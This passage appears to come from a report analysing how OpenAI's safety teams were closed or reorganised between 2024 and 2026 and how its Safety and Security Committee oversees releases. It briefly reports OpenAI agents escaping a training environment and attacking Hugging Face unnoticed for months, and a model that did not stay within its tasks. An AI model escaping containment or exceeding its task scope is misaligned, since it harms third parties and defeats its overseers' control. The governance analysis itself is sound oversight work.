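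On the Friday of Leike's posts, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. The company told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was reassigning them. Earlier that week, OpenAI had demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o. Superalignment had no formal role in approving models for release, so closing it did not remove an obstacle to that launch.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep raising the standard of its safety work, but they did not promise to restore the team or its chips. They emphasised rigorous testing of models under development, a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", whereas Superalignment had worked on the safety of systems that did not exist yet. Later in May OpenAI also formed a board committee to oversee safety decisions, but a committee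 of directors could not take over Superalignment's research.

### Whether dissolving the team ended its work

Salib (2024), a law professor, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the resignations of Sutskever and Leike were themselves evidence that OpenAI had given up on safety. He reasoned that both could have done well-paid, prestigious work on making AI more capable. If they believed that AI could be catastrophic, the leading AI company was the best place to do something about it, and they would leave only if it was clearly no longer committed to safety. Salib also considered whether OpenAI had come to think the danger was smaller, but he thought it irresponsible to disband the team on that basis after ten months, when the company's own experts still disagreed.

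The argument is more convincing for Leike than for Sutskever. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, which is reason enough to leave a company regardless of what it spends on safety. Salib also says little about the 25 people who stayed, and what they did next matters a great deal.

*Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (Holmes) considers the merits of putting the researchers in OpenAI's main research arm instead of keeping them "cloistered". People who work beside the teams training new models may learn of problems sooner and get their methods adopted more easily. But Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A separate team at least has a budget that outsiders can ask about. Once its members are spread across other projects, their managers can move them to more urgent work one at a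 time without having to announce it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best available count of staff departures. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. Those who left included John Schulman, another co-founder, and the researchers Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated their departures, and described "people sort of individually giving up". Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

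His figures are one former employee's estimate and cover several teams, so they do not show how many of Superalignment's own 25 left. They do suggest a serious loss of research capacity, mostly through resignations rather than an order to stop the work. The loss may affect work on current models as well as distant risks, since Goldman notes that researchers interested in AGI safety had produced some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models. Leike, for example, had helped invent the method of training on human ratings that made chatbots useful.

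### AGI Readiness

Five months later OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had a quite different job. It studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were ready to handle increasingly powerful AI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced on 23 October 2024 that he would leave OpenAI that Friday after more than six years. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he describes his role as advising the company's executives and board.

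Brundage's teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour. They also led the work on its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests OpenAI has run on it. Brundage credits both jointly to AGI Readiness and to Policy Research, the team he had led before it. This work changed how OpenAI released its models and gave his staff influence over releases, but not the power to delay one.

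Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree. Whether the company was on course to be ready in time was a harder question, and he thought the answer depended partly on regulation and on how its safety culture developed.

He gave three reasons for leaving. He had too little time for research he considered important, and OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive for him, though he accepted that a company needs some limits. He wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when he commented on AI policy. He had also already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

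Brundage's account is much milder than Leike's. Fortune (2024) reported his departure alongside a former researcher's copyright allegations and wrote that both raised serious questions about OpenAI's culture and direction. Yet Brundage encouraged people to work there and called recent board appointments steps in the right direction. People often speak kindly of an employer as they leave, so his praise deserves limited weight. Kokotajlo lends some support to the complaint about publishing. He had described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risks and the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff. Brundage, who had helped write the publication rules, did not go that far.

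OpenAI moved the team's economists to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and distributed everyone else among other teams. Brundage was also arranging to transfer some projects to Josh Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment. One policy researcher, whose work included tests for dangerous capabilities, left after the break-up and told colleagues that there no longer seemed to be room at OpenAI for that kind of work.

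Brundage explained where the people and some of the projects would go, but he named nobody who would take over as adviser to the board. That was probably the greatest loss, because directors depend heavily on managers for information, and Brundage's job included telling them where the company fell short. A clinical trial's monitoring committee has a stronger role, since a sponsor that rejects its advice should document why. Brundage did not publish the gaps he had reported, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI closed them.

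### What Mission Alignment did

Altman announced Achiam's team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving the company. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in the preceding weeks and transferred its seven employees. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and was to study how AI changes the world.

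News reports disagreed about the purpose of OpenAI's disbanded Mission Alignment team. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) described the team as working on the company's AI models, which would make it a successor to Superalignment. Platformer said its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI itself called the team a support function that helped employees and the public understand that mission and the effects of AI.

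The main job of Achiam's Mission Alignment team was to explain OpenAI's mission, and there is no good evidence that it did technical alignment research. OpenAI had a motive to make a team it had just closed sound unimportant, but Platformer, which broke the story and had no need to protect the company, described the team the same way. The confusion probably comes from the word "alignment", which in Superalignment meant making AI systems follow human intentions and in Mission Alignment meant keeping OpenAI and its staff in line with the company's mission.

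The Mission Alignment team may have done more than communications, however. Data Phoenix reports that it was also meant to keep OpenAI's internal operations consistent with the mission, and it was due to receive some of Brundage's projects. A small group that can ask colleagues whether a plan fits the company's stated purpose may do some good, but those colleagues can ignore it without consequence.

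吕 (2026) claims in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Achiam lost a right to review new products before launch when he became chief futurist. If so, Mission Alignment would be the only one of the three teams whose closure removed a check on releases. But 吕 cites no source, and neither Platformer's report nor OpenAI's description of the team supports the claim.

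A separate internal board at OpenAI reviewed new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati described this board in sworn testimony in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and said Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its review. This almost certainly happened before Mission Alignment had done any work, because Murati announced her departure on the day Altman announced Achiam's team. Achiam might later have joined such a board, but that would not have given his team a veto.

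OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation and said the team's members had moved to similar work. In July 2026 Achiam announced that he too would leave at the end of the month, after nearly nine years. He gave no single reason, and wrote that people could now pursue the same mission outside the leading AI companies.

### Whether the closures form one pattern

The three teams were separate efforts rather than successively weaker versions of one safety department. Calcalist calls AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment predecessors of the Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous abilities, but OpenAI already had a Preparedness team when it created Mission Alignment. Superalignment's researchers went into the wider research organisation, and neither Brundage's AGI Readiness team nor Achiam's Mission Alignment team took over its programme.

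The reasons for the closures also differed. Leike resigned in protest over OpenAI's priorities and his team's access to chips. Brundage wanted independence and more freedom to publish. Achiam was still at OpenAI when it closed his team, so his departure cannot have caused the closure. The evidence is too weak to show that Brundage and Achiam were safety researchers driven out by a company chasing profit.

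There is no sign that OpenAI needed consent from anyone outside the company to close these teams, and in each case the public learned of the closure from journalists or the departing head. Superalignment and AGI Readiness depended heavily on their leaders. When the chair of a trial's monitoring committee resigns, the sponsor normally finds another, because the charter still requires the committee to do its work. OpenAI could have appointed new heads for both teams but broke them up instead.

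None of the closures removed a formal check on releases. The strongest power anyone on these teams held was Sutskever's vote on the board. He used it against Altman in November 2023 and lost it soon afterwards, six months before Superalignment ended. The clearest losses were the research capacity of Sutskever's team and the independent-minded advice Brundage's team gave the board.

The projects that Brundage handed over show how duties can lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. Achiam was named as their recipient in October 2024. Sixteen months later, OpenAI moved his staff to other teams and gave him a different job, and by August 2026 he had also left. OpenAI may have continued some of the projects, but it has not publicly named anyone else responsible for them.

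## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the dispute over whether it was disbanded

OpenAI relied on its Preparedness team's tests when deciding whether a model was safe to release, so closing the team could affect the next launch. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied. The two agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over whether a group of specialists that no longer has its own head is still a team.

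### The team's heads from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some accounts date the team to December, when the company published the first Preparedness Framework. The framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

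Madry led the team for nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change, a few days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who found the move particularly alarming. This person said Madry had at one point been the only one in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all".

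Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managed it day to day. Around March 2025, Candela left the post to become what he called an intern on an OpenAI team working on healthcare. He announced the move on LinkedIn three weeks later. OpenAI told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the second version of the framework, which it published the day after his announcement.

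More than a year before the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI also told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, each concentrating on a different area, such as capabilities, evaluations or safeguards. It said it had recently put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was in charge of "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary.

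The head of preparedness post seems to have stayed empty for about ten months. On 27 December 2025 Altman advertised it at $555,000 a year plus equity and warned applicants that it would be stressful (Rogelberg, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, 2025). Altman wanted someone to work on cybersecurity, the release of biological capabilities, and the safety of systems that can improve themselves. Rogelberg names Madry as the previous head and omits Candela, which suggests that Candela's months in the job attracted little notice.

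On 3 February 2026, Altman gave the post to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said OpenAI was working on "extremely powerful models". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was not much time to do the work. He held the job for about six months.

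| Period | Head of Preparedness | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI moved him to AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He joined a healthcare team |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | Apparently nobody | Altman advertised the post in December |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to work on self-improving AI |

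The team therefore had no head for almost a third of the period from its founding to July 2026. OpenAI also announced arrivals much more readily than departures. Altman introduced Scandinaro publicly himself, but outsiders learned through a news report, a LinkedIn profile and another news report that the three heads had left the role. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a trial sponsor would report the removal of a committee member, but OpenAI had no comparable duty when it moved Madry.

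### July 2026: one executive for research and safety

On 10 July 2026, *Wired* reported on a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The company's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and the head of alignment, whose new title was VP of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, would replace him on an interim basis and report to Glaese.

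Chen attributed the change to OpenAI training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which he wrote had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also quotes his statement to *Wired* that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

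The merger also affected Preparedness, because Heidecke had been responsible for the evaluations for dangerous capabilities, as Stan notes. Scandinaro kept his post for the moment. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier that year. It is unclear whether he had reported to Heidecke or to someone more senior.

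The July merger was a reconstitution. By Stan's count, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

Putting one executive in charge of both safety and research can help or hinder a safety team. Suppose the testers want two more weeks with a model and the researchers want to move on. If the two groups have separate bosses, the testers' boss has good reason to argue their case, and the disagreement may go to someone senior to both. Glaese can settle it herself. She could order the delay immediately, which a head of safety without authority over research could not do. But she is also responsible for the research that the delay would hold up, and if she decides against the testers, the disagreement may never reach anyone else.

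### August 2026: the report and the denial

In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. It said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to study the implications of AI that can improve itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

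OpenAI gave two explanations. It called the change part of a "streamlining process" while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and after Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Streamlining suggests saving effort, whereas Brockman described putting more effort into safety, though the same reorganisation could do both.

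On 18 August a spokesperson told reporters, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", whereas in July her title had included the word "interim".

Engadget and The Next Web responded differently to OpenAI's denial. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that Scandinaro's removal as head was the only change to the team. It gave no source for this, and if the source was OpenAI, the correction does not independently support the denial. The Next Web kept its original article online under a note about the denial, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. It also noted that the *Financial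 Times* had not withdrawn its report.

| Question | *Financial Times* account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone still doing the work? | Yes | Yes |
| Who leads it? | Senior staff, with separate people for biological and cyber risk | Research leaders for three areas of risk |
| Where do those people sit? | In existing teams | In the Preparedness team, under Jain |
| Does the team still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | Yes |

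No one disputes that Scandinaro stopped being head, and OpenAI named no successor in its statement. That alone makes the change at least a reconstitution. It was also a disbandment if the team stopped existing as a unit.

The three leaders all report to Jain, but she is in charge of safety generally and may have several separate teams under her, so this doesn't settle whether the Preparedness team was disbanded. If the three leaders share a budget, plan their tests together and sign a single risk report before each launch, the team still exists without an overall head. If the cyber specialists have joined the security engineers, the biologists have joined the people who train models to refuse dangerous requests, and each leader reports separately, the team no longer exists, even if OpenAI still uses its name. OpenAI's statement is compatible with either arrangement.

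Both accounts are open to doubt. Brockman's description of a restructuring is hard to reconcile with Engadget's understanding that only the head had changed, unless he meant the July merger. But the *Financial Times* may have presented an old arrangement as a new one, since OpenAI had said in April 2025 that several teams shared the work. Scandinaro's appointment may have put one person in charge of these scattered specialists, and his removal may have left them without a single head again. If so, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had disbanded nothing, even if employees felt that the team had ended.

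This seems the most likely explanation, though Scandinaro might have gathered the specialists into one team during his six months. The evidence supports calling the change a reconstitution but does not establish that the team was disbanded.

### The case for putting risk specialists beside the engineers

According to The Next Web, a separate risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". Its members write a report on a model that other people built, and those people may read it late or not at all. Seating the specialists beside the engineers, as with Superalignment's researchers, is meant to get the engineers to listen sooner. The Next Web adds that many computer security departments have made the same change and considered it an improvement.

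Timing strengthens the argument for having testers work with the training team. If testers receive a model only when it is finished, any cut in the time before release shortens their testing. In April 2025, according to Obsolete, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had reduced its safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson said that such descriptions were not very fair and that its practices remained rigorous. Testers who work with the training team can examine early versions of a model and learn what to check in the final one. This appears to be what Chen wanted when he asked for safety to have an earlier role.

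Events before the reorganisation also show that a separate team is not enough. OpenAI still had a Preparedness team with its own head when models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Next Web reports that the breakout went on for months before anyone noticed it. This reflects poorly on the old structure, although securing the test environment may have been another team's job.

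Being close to the engineers doesn't guarantee safety staff enough time, however. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

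Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Most of his three and a half years there came before the July merger, so his essay is not a judgment of the merger. But he and Chen both described pressure from the company's new speed. Chen responded by bringing safety and research together so that they could coordinate at that speed, while Robinson thought the speed itself was a problem.

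### The case for a separate team

The main objection to dividing the work is that nobody may see all the results together. Suppose the cyber specialists find that a model can break into a hospital's network only if a person helps with two difficult steps. The self-improvement specialists find that the same model can work alone for days and invent ways around obstacles. Each group might reasonably conclude that the model falls short of the capability threshold in its area. Someone who read both reports would order another test to see whether the model could manage the two steps by itself.

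Jain could compare the results, since all three leaders report to her. So could the Safety Advisory Group, whose job is to review the assessments. The Next Web's claim that no single team now has the whole picture is therefore too strong unless both have stopped comparing the results. But Jain also has to manage the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and the advisory group can only review what the specialists send it. Someone whose whole job is to plan the tests can more easily notice that one is missing.

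The second objection is about responsibility. The Next Web argues that a named team used to make the decision when a model reached a critical threshold, and that people OpenAI has not identified now make it. This overstates the old team's power. By OpenAI's own description in 2025, the Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards, while Preparedness supplied much of the evidence. The complaint about identification is better founded. OpenAI has named Jain but not the three leaders in its statement, and Obsolete found that the 2025 framework did not name the advisory group's members either. Agarwal's one-year term as chair would have ended around February 2026.

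This kind of obscurity can also be a problem inside a company. A former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety procedures were so divided up that "I could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it. That was in 2025 or earlier, when the Preparedness team undoubtedly existed, so having a separate team had not solved the problem. Still, a single head gives worried colleagues an obvious person to ask.

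The specialists' independence also depends heavily on which manager has the most say over their careers in practice. An embedded tester helps the builders while assessing what they build, a mix of roles that the FDA advises a trial's main statistician to avoid. If the manager who sets the launch date also decides the tester's promotion, the tester has a reason to describe a borderline result as a pass. OpenAI says its risk leaders report to the head of safety, which would give them some protection. The Next Web describes them as senior people inside the teams shipping the product. Both could be right, because someone can sit with one team and report to another.

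In early August, days after the reported disbandment, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached the highest threshold in the framework. The company could evidently still act on a serious warning, but the episode is weak evidence for either the old or the new structure. The testing may have begun while Scandinaro was in charge, and OpenAI had not said who made the decision when The Next Web described it later that month. The order of events also does not show that the July change influenced the slowdown.

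Embedding relies on specialists being willing to give their colleagues bad news. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's leaders arguing that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

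Nothing in that account connects the three to Preparedness or to the July reorganisation, and OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them. Their warning is still relevant to the choice between the two structures, because a frightened specialist in a separate team can let the team's head report an unwelcome finding, but one working alone among the model's builders may have to report it in person.

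## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, can halt the release of a model. None of the teams the company closed or reorganised had that power. The committee has also become more independent of management. In September 2024 the board announced a new membership without the chief executive or any employees, and in October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure.

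### The committee of May 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after news that it had dissolved its Superalignment team. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman led the committee. The other members were five senior employees: Aleksander Madry, then head of Preparedness; Jakub Pachocki, the new chief scientist; and the heads of safety systems, alignment science and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company.

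The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions", not to do research. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, nevertheless described it as a new team with the same charge as the one Altman had dismantled.

The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and improving OpenAI's safety processes, then report to the board. OpenAI promised to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, but made no such promise about any it rejected.

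Several members were therefore reviewing their own work. For example, Madry's team ran the tests for dangerous capabilities, and the head of security was responsible for much of the security under review. This is sensible for an internal review, because people who run a process know where it fails. But the committee would be poorly placed to decide whether to release a model, because its employee members worked under the chief executive, who was also a member.

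### The reconstitution of September 2024

Two outsiders joined the committee: Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, in June, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, on 8 August, when OpenAI also appointed him to its board (OpenAI, 2024).

OpenAI published the results of the review on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee" with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement that Altman was leaving, but the list of members omitted him, Taylor and the five employees. Morris (2024) reported Altman's departure under the headline *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*.

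Altman seems to have agreed to the change. Independent governance was one of the recommendations the committee made while he was a member. The board then set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September, which needed the agreement of every director, including Altman.

heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* called the new committee "(almost) independent", which is about right. All four members were still OpenAI directors, and all four had served on the earlier version with Altman. But nobody on the new committee reported to him, so a member who wanted to delay a launch no longer had to oppose their own boss.

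### What the committee may do

In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI said that the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches, including having "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". This wording leaves unclear whether the committee can delay a release by itself or needs the board's support. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) attributed the authority to the committee and did not mention the full board.

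The 2024 wording also leaves unclear who decides when a concern has been addressed. If management decides, a delay might last only a few hours. heise online reported that the committee would have 90 days to act, but it probably confused this with the 90-day review, since OpenAI's announcement set no time limit on a delay.

The committee depends on company leaders for much of its information. They brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it receives regular reports on models before and after launch. It can also learn of problems through its regular contact with the safety and security teams. OpenAI also said the committee would approve a new framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches".

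OpenAI's first example of this oversight was the committee's review of the launch criteria and safety test results for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. However, OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on 12 September, three days before the board's resolution. If the review came before that launch, the old committee probably did it while Altman was still a member.

OpenAI has published summaries of the committee's powers but apparently not a full charter. A resolution of 15 September 2024 defines those powers. It was still unpublished in November 2025, and *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called on OpenAI to release it. The statement comes from the campaign Not For Private Gain and was signed by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups. OpenAI does not appear to have released the resolution since, so outsiders do not know how many votes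 it takes to halt a release, or whether the full board can overrule the committee.

### The attorneys general's conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI, a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, proposed to give up that control. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and turned to charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan. OpenAI then agreed that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which its directors normally have to balance against shareholders' interests.

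The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed by both sides, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out largely the same conditions. The committee must belong to the Foundation, not the company. It oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment" at both the Foundation and the company. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

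This last power resembles a monitoring committee's freedom to stop a trial for harm before any result has crossed a stopping boundary. It lets OpenAI's committee be stricter than the written rules, which is less dangerous than being more lenient. The California memorandum does not cover cases where the committee allows the release of a model that the thresholds would hold back.

California also required a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. The scope of that right depends on a practice that outsiders have not seen.

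Both states require the committee's chair to be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board, and Kolter was to be the first. This requirement does not apply to the other members. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives all the information that the company's directors regularly receive. California's memorandum does not set the committee's size, require any expertise, or specify how the Foundation appoints and removes members.

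When dealing with safety and security, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Much of this described powers OpenAI said the committee already had. Under California's text, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release. The main change was that OpenAI had now made these promises to officials who could take it to court.

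### How OpenAI could change the committee

The memorandum protects some features of the committee much better than others.

| Change | What California's memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| Moving the committee to the company, or ending its power to halt releases | This would break the agreement, which ends only if both parties consent in writing |
| Any other material change to its authority | Advance notice, with no set number of days |
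| A material amendment to the contract between the Foundation and the company | A copy sent "promptly" |
| A new chair | The new chair must not sit on the company's board |
| Other new members, or removing existing ones | No notice or consent |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | At least 21 days' written notice |

OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before moving its offices to another state, but it could announce a change to the committee's authority the day before making it. The 21-day notices must also contain all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the most important transactions. The memorandum applies neither provision to notices about the committee. Delaware separately requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover the removal of several members.

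The row on material changes leaves room for dispute. Suppose the committee can halt a release by a simple majority, and the Foundation's board changes the rule to require a unanimous vote. The committee could still halt releases, so OpenAI could argue that it had kept its promise, but any single member could now prevent a halt. California would probably call this a material change and expect notice. It is less clear whether California could forbid the change, because a duty to give notice of changes implies that OpenAI may make some of them.

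A clinical trial's monitoring committee must agree to its charter, but the published documents give OpenAI's committee no such protection. Its authority comes from the Foundation's board, which had 11 members by autumn 2026. If the committee has five members and the board decides by majority, the other six directors could rewrite the committee's powers even if every committee member objected. Altman, who has no vote on the committee, is one of those six directors and can vote on its powers.

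OpenAI also has no deadline like the one for a trial charter, so its board may change the committee's authority or members while the committee is considering a model. AI development has no single starting point that could serve as a deadline, but OpenAI could still keep the committee's rules and membership unchanged from the day it submits a model for review until the committee decides. Neither state required OpenAI to do so.

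The attorneys general are less able than the FDA to punish a late change, because OpenAI doesn't need their approval to release a model. California would have to sue in San Francisco, probably after the release.

In one respect OpenAI's committee is stronger than its medical counterpart, because it can order a halt instead of just recommending one.

### New members in 2026

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano worked until 2021 at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training models on human ratings. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

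Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the Foundation, he will only observe the company's board, without a vote. The difference matters because the restructuring conditions gave the Foundation a year to have two directors who did not sit on both boards, Kolter and one other. Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline.

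In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also called on the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

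The FDA would hesitate over a candidate with such strong views, because a trial needs members who can accept either result. But a member who expects trouble may be a useful counterweight on a committee that oversees a company eager to launch products. He also brought technical knowledge of AI safety, which only Kolter clearly had among the four members in 2024.

Two other directors, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July. Both sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. OpenAI has not announced any change to the committee's remit in 2026.

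### Whether the committee has ever stopped a release

There appears to be no public record of the committee delaying or halting a model. After the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic named Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

Two decisions about the Astra models in September 2026 could have tested this. OpenAI released Astra at the start of the month, after finding that it met the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework. According to a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, published by InternetUA, the committee has the final say over releases such as Astra's. If so, the committee must at least have allowed the launch, but its reasons are not public.

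At the end of the month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that it had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Both described holding the model back as OpenAI's decision. The committee may have insisted on it, or managers may have decided before the question reached the committee.

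There is no record of the committee halting a release, but this is weak evidence that it is passive. Managers who expect a refusal may fix or withdraw a model before asking for approval, and most trial committees also recommend continuing at most meetings. But a trial that stops early normally reports why, so outsiders can eventually see what its committee did. The public record might look the same whether OpenAI's committee blocked several models or approved every one without discussion.

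The power to halt releases also does little to prevent harm that occurs before a release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a training environment, which required no launch approval. But the committee oversees development as well as deployment and can require safeguards, so it could have demanded stronger containment if it had known of the weakness. In September, TechCrunch reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered its question about his view of the company's response.

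Some safety staff still see the committee as a place to take complaints. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October addressed their public letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained that these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

### Directors with two roles

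The most serious criticism is that some committee members serve on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. By autumn 2026, Kolter and Christiano were the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who did not also sit on the company's board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the committee, three of its five members are also directors of the company whose models they may have to stop. In a simple majority vote, Kolter and Christiano would need at least one of those three to vote with them.

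*OpenAI Report Card* argues that such directors will struggle to put the mission first while also seeking a higher valuation for the company. It cites court documents showing that D'Angelo held a personal stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Cerebras presumably benefits from rapid growth at OpenAI, though the stake is not tied to any particular release. The FDA's advice on vetting trial committee members' financial interests addresses this kind of problem.

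Even directors who serve only the Foundation have a reason to favour growth. The Foundation owned 26% of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee towards speed. The group also doubted that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff. The memorandum contains no clause requiring the Foundation to staff the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* claims that it does. It entitles the Foundation to reasonable help from the company's employees free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree about how much.

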